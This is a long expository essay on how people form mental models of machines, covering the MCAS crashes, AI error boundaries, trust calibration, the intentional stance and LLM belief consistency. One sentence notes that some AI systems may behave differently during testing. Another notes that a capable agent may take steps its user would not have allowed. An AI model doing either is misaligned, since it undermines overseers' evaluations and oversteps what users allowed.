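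On 29 October 2018, the sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) lists several contributing factors, including the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training, which made it harder for crews to respond.

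The crew could not have worked out several things about the aircraft from the model they had:

- MCAS stopped when a pilot used the electric switches to raise the nose, but if the sensor reading was still high it started again five seconds later. A pilot could easily take each pause as a sign that the problem was over.
- Pulling back on the control column normally stopped the stabiliser from automatically pushing the nose down. It did not stop MCAS.
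- MCAS worked only with the flaps retracted. The crew extended the flaps during the flight, which stopped it, and then retracted them, which let it start again.

In Heymann and Degani's terms, the column was an augmenting fault, because the pilots' model included using it to stop the movement, which did not work. The repeated movement was close to a blocking state, because the pilots could see the trim wheels turning in the cockpit but their model did not account for it.

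The aircraft's previous flight partly supports Boeing's reasoning. That crew had the same faulty sensor, switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely without knowing that MCAS existed. They attributed the stabiliser's movement to the speed trim system, which they did know about, and reported that it was running in the wrong direction. So a person can find the right action with the wrong explanation, but the next crew, who had the same manual, did not switch off the motor.

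Boeing had tested its assumption about how pilots would respond, but not under realistic conditions. In a safety recommendation report on the aircraft's certification, the US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that the simulator tests reproduced the unwanted stabiliser movement but not the sensor failure that could cause it. A false sensor reading also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude, so real crews had to recognise the stabiliser problem while dealing with these other warnings.

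By the time Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, Boeing had told airlines about MCAS and the regulator had issued instructions for dealing with it. The crew switched off the stabiliser motor, but they were flying too fast to turn the stabiliser by hand. The data suggest that they switched the motor back on, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again. Adding MCAS to the manual would not have solved that problem. The aircraft also needed a better design, and Boeing later changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once each time the reading rose.

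The case counts against Boeing's simplification more than against simplified models in general. A short description of when MCAS started, paused and stopped would have covered all three points in the list above without explaining the software inside. A device model might still have helped, as it did for people handling faults on the phaser bank. A pilot who knew that MCAS depended on a single sensor could have connected the stall warning, the conflicting instruments and the stabiliser to one cause.

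Heymann and Degani's method would have exposed the gap in the manual only if the engineers' description of the aircraft had included a false sensor reading. Without one, MCAS would rarely have activated, and leaving it out of the manual would have looked safe. The people who approved the manual also had an incomplete description of the aircraft. The House committee found that the regulator's training specialists did not know that Boeing was extending MCAS to operate at low speeds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that the certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function.

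### Machines the method does not fit

Heymann and Degani treat the description of the machine and the task as "given and beyond dispute". They also assume that the machine is deterministic, so the same event in the same state always has the same result. Engineers can nearly meet these requirements for a transmission and, with more difficulty, for an autopilot, but a large language model meets none of them.

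A chatbot's answers depend partly on chance, so it isn't deterministic. Removing the chance would make its answers repeatable but would not produce a usable list of states. Every new input puts the network in a different state, and nobody knows how to sort those states into modes that matter to a user, such as "will summarise this document correctly" and "will not".

The network's weights fully determine its calculations, but not what counts as a correct answer. The user's task isn't fixed either. The driver of the vehicle needs to know three modes, whereas people ask a chatbot for recipes, legal advice and computer code, and different distinctions matter for each use. An engineer can't prove that a detail is safe to hide without knowing what the user will want to do.

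The method still suits the ordinary software around a network. Suppose a coding assistant has one mode in which it proposes changes to files and another in which it makes them, and the user can approve a single action or all later actions of the same kind. Programmers wrote these states and the transitions between them, so they can check whether the user can always tell from the display if the assistant could delete a file without asking. They can't use the same check to find out whether it would delete the right file.

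## The view that people need to know where the machine fails

Experience with a coding assistant might let a user predict whether it will delete the right file, which a proof about its modes can't do. Someone who has used the assistant for months may have noticed that it edits short scripts reliably but makes mistakes in projects that contain several copies of the same file. That person can decide when to check its work, even if they don't know what happens inside it.

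Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) argue in *Beyond Accuracy* that people who must accept or override an AI system's recommendations need to know where it fails. In one example, a system predicts which patients are likely to return to hospital, and a doctor uses its predictions to decide whom to enrol in a costly programme for such patients. To avoid trusting the system too much or too little, she has to know which patients it gets wrong.

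A system's error boundary separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. Bansal and colleagues write it as a function f(x, h(x)), which takes a case x and the system's output h(x) and gives "true" if the output is correct and "false" if it isn't. The system's decision boundary is different. It separates the patients the system expects to return from those it doesn't, and the system can be wrong about patients in either group. The doctor's mental model can be an equally simple rule for which patients to trust the system on.

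This function does not include how the system reaches its output. Bansal and colleagues accept that people also form models of how a system works and that these models matter for collaboration, but they point out that explaining how it works may not reveal when it will fail. If a doctor knew the error boundary perfectly, learning the mechanism would not improve her decisions about whether to accept or override the system's output.

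### What makes an error boundary easy to learn

In practice the doctor has to learn the boundary from a limited number of patients, and some boundaries are harder to learn than others. Bansal and colleagues describe two properties of the boundary and one of the task that should make a difference:

- Parsimony is how simply someone can describe the boundary. "It fails for young patients with low blood pressure" is one combination of two conditions. "It fails for young patients with low blood pressure and for old patients with high blood pressure" is two combinations, so it is less parsimonious.
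- Stochasticity is how far the description fails to separate mistakes from successes. If the system is wrong about every young patient with low blood pressure and right about everyone else, the boundary is not stochastic. If it is right about 10% of those young patients, the boundary is more stochastic.
- Dimensionality is the number of features that describe each case, such as age, blood pressure and weight. With more features there are more possible boundaries to consider.

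A boundary can look random to one person and clear to another. Two patients may seem identical to the doctor but differ in the lab results the system uses, so she sees it succeed with one and fail with the other for no apparent reason.

To test these ideas, the researchers built a game set on an assembly line. Objects of different shapes, colours and sizes appear one at a time, and an AI system called Marvin labels each one defective or not. The player can accept the label or press a "compute" button that always gives the right answer. Accepting a correct label earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one costs 16 cents, and computing earns nothing. So accepting is worthwhile only if Marvin is more than 80% likely to be right.

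The game assigned the true labels at random, so players could not learn to spot defects themselves. All they could learn was when Marvin failed, and nobody told them anything about how it worked. Each version of the game had 25 players from an online marketplace. The researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. This may also have removed some who tried but never found the boundary, so the results may overstate how well people learn.

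On average, players came closer to the best possible choices as the game went on, but learning could be uneven, as it was for one player. Marvin was wrong about small circles of any colour. The player learned to override Marvin on small red circles but kept losing money on small blue ones. She then learned about the blue ones, but made another mistake on a red one. After about 45 rounds she made very few wrong choices.

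Players scored higher when one combination of features described Marvin's errors than when describing them took two. Scores generally fell as the number of visible features rose. However, adding a condition to a single combination raised scores. The researchers attribute this to the errors becoming more specific.

Random errors hurt players' choices most when they occurred both among objects that fitted the rule and among those that didn't. In three versions, Marvin was wrong about 100%, 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted a rule and about no others, and the share of players choosing the best action rose to 100% over the game. In the fourth version, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the rest, and the share stayed close to 50%.

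Part of that difference may come from the payoffs. In the first three versions, accepting Marvin's label for an object outside the rule always earned 4 cents. In the fourth it earned an average of 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so a player had much less to gain from finding the boundary and could sensibly distrust Marvin everywhere. The result still counts against this view, because most real AI systems make at least a few mistakes of every kind.

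Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers choose systems whose errors people can learn to predict. If two systems are about equally accurate, the one whose errors are less random is the better partner. A slightly less accurate system can also be better if people avoid more mistakes by knowing when to override it.

### When a better machine makes a worse team

A person's knowledge of a system's errors can suddenly become outdated if the developer replaces the system. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who has used a system with 95% accuracy for a year and found that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a new version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and keeps trusting it on those patients.

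They measure the risk with a compatibility score, which is the share of the cases the old system got right that the new one also gets right:

C = (cases both systems get right) ÷ (cases the old system got right)

Suppose the old system is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one is right on 85, but the new one is wrong on 10 of the 80 that the old one got right. It is still right on the other 70, so the score is 70/80, or 0.875. It is also right on 15 of the 20 cases that the old system got wrong.

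Marvin's payoffs show how this update affects a user who knows exactly where the old system fails and computes those cases, and a user who accepts everything.

| Earnings over 100 cases | Old system | New system, at first | New system, once the careful user has learned its errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful user | 320 cents | 120 cents | 340 cents |
| User who accepts everything | 0 cents | 100 cents | 100 cents |

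The careful user keeps accepting the machine's answers on the 80 cases she used to trust, and loses 160 cents on the 10 new errors. She gains nothing from the 15 improvements because she still computes those cases herself. The update helps the inattentive user but harms the careful one, at least until she learns the new boundary. If the new system had still been right on all 80 cases and on 5 others, she would have lost nothing.

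New errors matter only where the user had trusted the old system, so the same update can be harmless to one person and dangerous to another. The score counts all new errors anyway, because a developer with many users can't keep track of where each of them trusts the system.

In an experiment with the Marvin game, Bansal and colleagues raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% halfway through 150 rounds. Players' scores improved when the update introduced no new errors, but when it introduced some, players scored worse than they would have with the less accurate version.

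The researchers also checked whether ordinary training produces compatible updates. They used data on repeat offending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, each time training one system on 200 examples and its replacement on 5,000. The replacements performed better, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. A jump from 200 examples to 5,000 is larger than most updates, so these scores may be unusually low.

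A developer can raise the compatibility score by changing what training minimises. Training normally minimises a loss L, a number that grows as the system's outputs get worse. Bansal and colleagues minimise L + λD instead, where D is the loss on only the cases the old system got right and λ is the weight given to D. With a larger λ, the new system gets more of those cases right but may be less accurate overall. In their tests, the first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only a little, and later gains reduced it more.

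### Knowing the design and knowing the behaviour

Someone who knows how a system works may still have to watch it fail to learn what errors it makes. Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*. They studied a neural network called WordBot, which gave one-word hints while a player tried to guess a target word. WordBot had access to a database of everyday facts that included plenty about Paris, such as the Eiffel Tower and the cafés. A person who knew about the database would expect good hints, but WordBot's hints for "Paris" were "city", "usa" and "plant".

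The researchers had to analyse many games to find out what WordBot could do. They judged 35% of its hints about places to be bad, but only 11% of its hints about food. They then had 89 people play 5 or 10 rounds online and rate statements about it. Players who won at least as often as the median had more accurate beliefs on three points:

| Statement about WordBot | Average agreement, more wins | Average agreement, fewer wins | What it did |
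|---|---|---|---|
| It adjusts its hints after wrong guesses | 3.9 | 4.6 | Rarely |
| It remembers earlier games | 3.6 | 4.4 | Never |
| It gives many hints that are opposites of the word | 3.5 | 4.6 | 11% of the time |

Familiarity with coding or machine learning did not predict who won, and people who played 10 rounds did not have more accurate beliefs than people who played 5. Gero and colleagues conclude that to know what an AI system will do, someone has to study its behaviour as well as understand the technology.

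The study doesn't show that better beliefs led to more wins, since people may have learned more about WordBot by winning. The two groups also didn't differ significantly on which subjects WordBot handled well, the survey's closest item to an error boundary. Whether WordBot remembers earlier games depends on how its makers built it, so every player could have learned this from one line in a manual, much as Lin's account of a chatbot's memory would help its users. Knowing the design would therefore have helped these players, although it misled people about Paris.

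A small experiment on writing more strongly supports the idea that people can use a machine without knowing how it works. In *From Use to Oversight*, 48 people wrote a cover letter with an AI assistant that occasionally suggested ungrammatical text. Some had read a description of what the assistant does, and others of how it works. Those who had read how it works understood the assistant better and found it more usable, but their letters contained more grammatical errors.

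### Judging a system from a few cases

Nobody can try a general-purpose system on every kind of question, so people have to infer its abilities from a few answers. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, asked 203 people to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, people estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or a language model. The researchers chose human and AI partners with similar scores.

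People who never saw the real scores thought the AI had got 3.0 more questions right per set than they themselves had, but thought a human partner had got only 0.8 more. Other participants saw the real scores after every set and adjusted their estimates mostly within the first four to six sets. After all 16 sets, they still rated the better AI partners about 0.6 points higher than equally good human partners.

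To estimate the ability people attributed to a partner, the researchers applied item response theory, a method from educational testing, to the scores people guessed for that partner. The theory explains a test score by the difference between the test-taker's ability and the difficulty of the questions, or θ = a − d.

People noticed that a partner was better at some subjects than others. But they expected an AI's abilities in different subjects to rise and fall together much more than a person's, although the real patterns were nearly the same for both. Their estimates for each subject stayed too close to the AI's overall average. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias. People affected by it may learn how good a system is overall without learning where it fails.

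Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied one step of this reasoning. People estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to another question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 kinds of task. When they paired questions at random, most people kept their original estimate. A small language model could predict from the text of the questions when people would revise, so people generalise in fairly consistent ways.

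These inferences determine what people use a system for, and so how well it performs in practice. Vafa and colleagues express this performance as the sum over all questions of h(x|f) × t(x, f(x)). The term h is the share of people's use that goes to question x, and t is 1 if the system f answers it correctly and 0 if not. A system that can answer more questions correctly than another can still score lower if people more often ask it questions it gets wrong.

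They give the example of one system that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user correctly concludes that the first does only arithmetic, and so gets no wrong answers from it. The user then sees the second succeed at multivariable calculus and trusts it with single-variable calculus too. If the questions are divided equally among the three subjects, a third of the second system's answers will be wrong, even though it can do everything the first can and more.

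The researchers found that larger models did better on the questions people would choose for them when mistakes mattered little. When mistakes mattered a lot, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse, because short interactions made people overconfident in them. GPT-4 is now an old model and later ones make far fewer mistakes, so this finding is historical. The calculus example doesn't depend on any particular model, but only newer experiments can show how people judge current systems.

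*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested whether people judge an assistant afresh when they use it for a different task. The 240 participants checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about pictures. On each trial they could let a simulated AI answer for them, and then they saw the correct answer. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures.

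People carried their beliefs about the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. Someone whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. The researchers call this irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since an assistant that does one thing well may be more likely to do others well, and participants had no way of knowing that this one's accuracy varied so much. But carrying over an estimate would have misled anyone who moved from pictures to grammar.

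People also learned slowly within each task. Suppose someone thinks the AI is right 60% of the time, and believes this as firmly as if they had seen 9 earlier answers. After one wrong answer, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, would lower the estimate to 54%. On average, people revised their estimates by about half as much as the rule requires. These estimates strongly predicted whether people let the AI answer. People who were more confident in their own ability let it answer less often.

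AI systems can fail at things people find easy and succeed at things people find hard, a pattern researchers call a jagged frontier. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected failures on easy tasks to put people off more than failures on hard ones. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. Depending on the group, one, three or five attempts failed, and the failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. People then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded.

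Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. People bid 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. This result concerns how much people used the tool overall. It doesn't show whether they bid more for the diagrams it could draw, which knowing its error boundary would let them do.

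Anthis and colleagues suggest that people's response to a jagged frontier depends on whether the errors fall where they expect them and how clearly they can see the pattern. A calculator's abilities are nothing like a person's, but people use it without hesitation because they know what it can do. In the experiment, both patterns of error were probably about equally easy to see. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), published in July in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI error.

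### Learning what a machine's confidence means

A system can also help people spot its errors by attaching a confidence score to each answer. The scores are misleading if, for example, the system is right only 60% of the time when it states 90% confidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for this. They showed 200 people an AI's answers to a visual puzzle, each with its stated confidence, and asked them to judge whether each answer was right. The puzzle had no real solution, so people could succeed only by learning what the scores meant.

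The AI was right half the time in every group. In one group, high confidence meant the answer was probably right, and low confidence meant it was probably wrong. In a second group the confidence scores were all too high, and in a third they were all too low. In the last group the scores were reversed, so the AI was more likely to be right when its stated confidence was low.

| Confidence scores | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 | Correct judgments, trials 41–50 |
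|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People needed only 50 trials to correct for scores that were too high or too low. Reversed scores were much harder to correct for. In the group that saw them, 44% of people failed to get above 60% correct in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

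Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which people convert the stated confidence c into their own estimate v of the chance that the AI is right:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

The number b is a person's general trust in the AI, and w is how much weight they give to its stated confidence. After each trial, the model adjusts both in proportion to how wrong the person's estimate was. In the group whose scores were too high, b fell from about 0.6 to −1.9, while w rose from roughly 0.5 to 2.8. With the starting values, a person seeing a stated confidence of 60% would estimate about a 70% chance that the AI was right. With the final values, they would estimate about 32%. The AI in that group was usually wrong when it stated less than about 75%, so people had learned to distrust it where they should. People who saw reversed scores needed a negative w to cope, and many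 never developed one.

These people had an easier task than most AI users. They learned immediately after every trial whether the AI had been right, and they had only one number to interpret. Someone who asks a chatbot about a legal problem may not find out for months, or ever, whether the answer was correct.

### Cases unlike the past ones

The main objection to this view is that an error boundary learned from past cases doesn't help people with new kinds of case. The factory inspector, for example, knows that the machine judges metal parts well and plastic ones badly. If the factory starts making ceramic parts, the inspector can't tell from this whether the machine will judge them well or badly.

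The player who lost money on small blue circles had the same problem. As long as Marvin had failed only on small red circles, the evidence fitted both "Marvin fails on small circles" and "Marvin fails on small red circles". The player could find out which was true only by meeting a small blue circle, and accepting the wrong label for it cost 16 cents, whereas a similar mistake in a hospital might kill a patient. Someone who knew that Marvin's camera blurred small curved edges could have predicted the failure, because the blur would affect circles of any colour. Likewise, people who had a device model of Kieras and Bovair's control panel could reason about faults they had never seen.

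Developers face a similar difficulty. Vafa and colleagues point out that even a standard benchmark can mislead if people later use a system for cases that differ from those in the test. Some systems may also behave differently during testing, which would make the results even less reliable.

A supporter of the view can reply that people should assume the machine gets any unfamiliar kind of case wrong until they have evidence otherwise. In the Marvin game, this means pressing "compute" for every new kind of object, which gives up a possible 4 cents to avoid a possible loss of 16. Knowing the mechanism may not be a better guide if the machine is a learned system, as WordBot's hints for "Paris" showed. People also don't have to discover every failure for themselves. Kelly and colleagues suggest introducing users to an AI's strengths and weaknesses before they start, and Bansal and colleagues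 suggest tools that describe the error boundary directly.

The reply works well for ceramic parts, because the inspector can see that they are new. It works less well for chatbots, because two requests can look alike to a user but differ in a way that affects the network, so the user may not realise that the second is a new kind of case. The cautious rule also assumes that people have something better to fall back on. Marvin's players had a button that was always right, but someone who asks a chatbot to translate a contract from a language they can't read has no answer of their own.

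## The view that people should understand the machine by its goals

Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) argue in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* that people can anticipate a machine in new situations if they understand what it is trying to achieve. In their example, a self-driving car that has to change lanes quickly to make a right turn suddenly brakes and merges behind another car. A passenger who knows that the car puts safety well ahead of speed will expect this, even on an unfamiliar road, while one who doesn't may be surprised and frightened.

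The well-informed passenger doesn't need to know how the car's software works and may never have seen it make a mistake. The main attraction of understanding a machine by its goals is that a goal may stay the same when the situation changes, whereas knowing the machine's past errors helps little with a new kind of case. This depends on people identifying the goal correctly.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

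The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave this view its best-known form. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagined a person playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. The player can use any of three strategies, which Dennett called stances:

- In the physical stance, the player works from the machine's actual physical state and the laws of nature, tracing the energy through the circuits until the computer prints a move. This would work in principle, but there are far too many variables for anyone to do it.
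- In the design stance, the player works from what each part is for and assumes that it does its job. Someone who knew the program could follow its instructions and arrive at the same move.
- In the intentional stance, the player assumes that the computer has certain goals and certain information, and will make the most rational move given both.

Kieras and Bovair's diagram of the phaser bank helps people make design-stance predictions because it shows the parts and how they connect. A correct list of a machine's modes also helps people make these predictions, but describes the machine more abstractly.

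Which stance to take depends on the job. Someone playing chess against the computer takes the intentional stance, someone redesigning the program takes the design stance, and someone repairing the computer takes the physical stance. Only the physical stance can predict a breakdown. Design-stance predictions fail if a part breaks. Intentional-stance predictions can fail even when every part works, because a flaw in the program can make it give away its queen when no rational player would.

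Dennett thought the best chess programs of his day were so complex that even their designers could not predict their moves by following the code. He said an opponent could refuse to think about the computer's goals, but would then lose to it.

### Why goals can predict behaviour

People can predict behaviour from a goal, without knowing the mechanism, if something has already shaped the mechanism to serve that goal. Programmers did this for the chess computer, and natural selection did it for animals. Someone who has never studied mice can predict which way a mouse will go if it can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another. Dennett was willing to bet that more than 900 of 1,000 American mathematicians would answer "thirty-five" if he asked them for seven times five. He would have expected the same answer from Martians, so a correct prediction of this kind shows nothing about how a brain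 or a program works inside.

To predict what a system will do, Dennett asks what the most rational action would be, given the constraints on the system and the information it has, including any misinformation, as well as its goals. In chess, the goals include checkmate and winning pieces, the rules are constraints, and the information includes where the pieces stand.

A person who knows a machine's goal can still mispredict what it will do if they overlook a constraint. Someone who knows what a thermostat is for, but not that the furnace runs at one speed, may turn the dial up too far, as Kempton's valve theorists did. It also helps to know when the machine is acting on false information. A pilot who knew what MCAS was for, and that its sensor reading was wrong, could have expected it to start again after every pause.

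Even with all of this, the prediction can fail if the machine is better than the person at finding the best action. Dennett mentioned this as one of several weaknesses, but it has become more important since 1971 because chess programs now beat every human player. An opponent can be almost certain that the program will win without knowing what it will play next. Anyone who could predict all its moves could play as well as it does. Similarly, someone who gives a task to a very capable software agent may be confident about the result but unable to foresee the steps, some of which they might not have allowed.

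### How people explain what robots do

People take the intentional stance without being told to. If a robot arm moves straight towards a cup, for instance, people may infer that the robot wants to reach the cup (*Here's What I've Learned*, 2021). De Graaf and Malle looked for signs of such inferences in what people say when they explain a robot's behaviour (*People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences*, 2019). Datteri describes their method as a fine-grained analysis of these explanations (*Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, 2025).

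The wording of an explanation can show whether the speaker thinks a robot acted for a reason. "It went round the table because it wanted to reach the door" gives a reason and names a desire. "It went round the table because the door was on the other side" also gives a reason, but doesn't mention the robot's beliefs or desires. "It hit the table because its wheel slipped" gives only a cause, which is how people explain accidents. Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, report that people spontaneously use the same set of explanations for robots as for humans, and cite de Graaf and Malle's study as evidence.

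This shows how people make sense of robots, but not whether their explanations are correct or help anyone predict what a robot will do next. To find that out, researchers have to show people a robot with a known goal and test their predictions.

### Robots that show people their goals

People who work together often exaggerate a movement to make clear what they are reaching for. According to *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017), a robot can do the same by deliberately taking a less efficient path. *Here's What I've Learned* proposes that while a robot is learning what a person wants, it can choose its questions to show what it has learned so far.

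Huang and colleagues tried to teach people a more complicated goal, the way a simulated car trades safety against speed and comfort. The car gave each possible path a score:

R = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + θ₃φ₃ + θ₄φ₄ + θ₅φ₅

Each φ measures one feature of the path: closeness to another car, acceleration, change from the starting speed, turning, and distance from the goal. Each θ is the weight the car gives to that feature, and the car takes the path with the highest score. A passenger doesn't need to know these numbers, only roughly which features matter more to the car. But on an empty highway the car stays in its lane at the speed limit whatever its weights are, so a passenger can learn very little there. The researchers therefore had a computer choose the most informative examples:

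1. It starts with many sets of weights that a person might consider, all equally likely.
2. For each of a large number of road situations, it works out the path the car would really take and the path it would take under each of the other sets.
3. It estimates how watching the real path would change the person's beliefs, using Bayes' rule: P(θ | paths) ∝ P(θ) × P(path 1 | θ) × P(path 2 | θ) and so on.
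4. It picks the situation that most raises the probability of the true weights, then looks for another, up to ten in all.

The third step requires an assumption about how people reason. A perfect reasoner would need only one example to reject any set of weights that did not produce exactly the path on the screen. Real people can't see such small differences. The researchers tried five looser assumptions, and the best was that people reject a set of weights only if its path would look clearly different on the road.

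They tested these assumptions on 161 people, who watched the chosen examples and then saw six new situations. For each situation, people picked which of four paths they thought the car would take and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The rating counted for them if they were right and against them if wrong. People taught under the best assumption scored significantly higher than people who saw the single "perfect" example, but most of the other assumptions gave little improvement. Showing people more examples did not help by itself.

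The researchers then compared their method with letting people watch the car in eight randomly chosen situations. The method's examples did not work significantly better. People who had seen the car speed up and merge in front of another car, but had never seen it brake and merge behind one, tended to think it would always merge in front. They did worse on the manoeuvre they hadn't seen than people who had seen neither. When the researchers added examples so that people saw every kind of manoeuvre, the method worked significantly better than random examples, but only just (p = 0.049, not corrected for multiple comparisons).

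That mistake suggests many people learned a habit instead of a goal. Someone who understood how the car weighs safety against speed would know that it might merge in front when there is room and behind when there isn't. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may copy patterns of behaviour rather than work out the goal behind them. People therefore struggled to infer a goal made up of five numbers, even with examples chosen to reveal it.

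### Traits that people add

Dennett accepted that the intentional stance is a form of anthropomorphism, but he considered it an innocent one. A person who takes the stance has to assume only that the system perceives, acts and is rational, not that it shares any human hopes, pleasures or weaknesses. Critics worry that ordinary people assume much more.

Thellman and de Graaf showed 155 people a video in which someone tried to trick Pepper, a humanoid robot, by moving a ball from under a blue cup to under a red one while Pepper was looking the other way. People could reasonably expect Pepper to act as if the ball were still under the blue cup, but 19% of the participants attributed its behaviour to a belief that the person was deceiving it. To have that belief, a robot would have to represent what someone else was thinking, which Thellman and de Graaf argue robots generally can't do. The participants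 who attributed this belief to Pepper were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a negotiation. The study didn't randomly assign people to interpret Pepper this way, so something else about them might explain the difference.

A robot's human-like body may encourage such beliefs, but a description alone can too. For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2026), Chen, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch one of three videos about language models, or none. The videos lasted under five minutes and differed in only one section, which the researchers modelled on Dennett's three stances. One presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and explained what they are good for. The third presented them as companions with their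 own intentions. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

| Type of capacity | Companion video | All other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as remembering or reasoning | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, which included having intentions and holding beliefs | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the overall ratings even when the researchers left out the five capacities it had mentioned, so viewers had drawn conclusions beyond what it said. It did not make them trust language models more; average trust in the models' outputs was 4.3 after the companion video and 4.8 after the tool video. Ratings for the group of capacities that included beliefs and intentions stayed low throughout, which suggests that people can talk about what a machine wants without thinking that it literally wants anything.

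Nine months later, in August 2025, the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new people and added a test of reliance. For each of eight difficult factual questions, participants read a response from a fictional language model called Theta and then chose between two possible answers. Half of Theta's responses were wrong, and half of them contradicted themselves. The companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities but had no clear effect on reliance. People gave the same answer as Theta 77% of the time after the companion video, 75% after the machine video, 74% after the tool video and 76% after no video.

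The machine video did make people warier of responses that contradicted themselves. Its viewers agreed with 57% of these responses, compared with 62% across all participants. This caution may be useful, but half of the contradictory responses gave the correct answer, so doubting them was not a reliable way to spot errors.

The experiment shows that a short message can change what people believe about a machine's mind without much changing how they use it, at least in a quiz with nothing at stake. It doesn't show what the intentional stance alone does to people, because the companion video combined that stance with the idea of the machine as a friend. A chess player can ask what the computer is trying to achieve without thinking of it as a friend.

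People who use language models heavily may act on their beliefs about them more than people in a short experiment do. For *Beyond Tools*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven people who used language models for both work and personal decisions. One student let ChatGPT choose her courses and housing because she saw it as rational and consistent, whereas people's advice might depend on their mood or on earlier conversations. Two others saw language models as average decision-makers. One of the two relied on a model for social decisions, where he considered himself worse than average, but went to colleagues for research ideas.

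The other consulted ChatGPT instead of his friends about impulse purchases because he thought it tended to tell people what they wanted to hear, and he expected it to approve. He may have understood the machine's behaviour better than the student who thought it rational, but he used that understanding to justify buying things he didn't need. Seven people are too few to show how common any of these beliefs are.

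### Whether language models act on beliefs

Researchers can test the student's belief that ChatGPT is rational and consistent. If a language model acts as though it has beliefs, its answer to one question should help an observer predict its answers to related ones. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this on nine models in three settings: deciding whether to test patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments.

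For each of 500 cases in each setting, they gave a model 16 different prompts. Three asked how likely something was, such as the patient having the disease. The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, often by presenting the same choice in different ways. For example, a model might receive any of these instructions:

- Recommend a test if the chance of disease is above 33.3%.
- Treat a missed case as twice as bad as an unnecessary test.
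- Take a bet that wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not.

If p is the chance of disease, the bet is worth taking when 2p > 1 − p, which simplifies to p > 1/3. A consistent decision-maker would therefore respond to all three the same way.

Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 responses to a case. They related it to each yes-or-no decision by a simple formula:

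log(P(yes) / P(no)) = α + β × log(z / (1 − z))

Here α sets how high the belief must be before the model tends to say yes, and β sets how sharply its decisions depend on the belief. The researchers estimated z from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others. Given two cases in which a highly capable model had responded differently, the method matched the responses to the right cases roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the best models, predictions stayed accurate even when the setting or the way of presenting the choice was new to the method. Less capable models were much harder to predict, and many of them required stronger evidence when the choice was presented as a bet.

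Users can't fit a statistical model to hundreds of responses, but they may not have to, because asking the best language models for the probability once gave over 90% of the predictive power of using all the other responses. This evidence is more favourable than some earlier work that Smolin and Wilder cite, such as a 2025 paper by Pal and colleagues, which argued that language models' stated confidence doesn't match their actions.

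The findings only partly support the student. In a further test, Smolin and Wilder had two models of different ability reason about the same case several times, stating a probability at the end of each attempt. About half of the variation in the answers came from which line of reasoning the model happened to follow. A user who starts a new conversation may therefore get different advice, based on a somewhat different belief.

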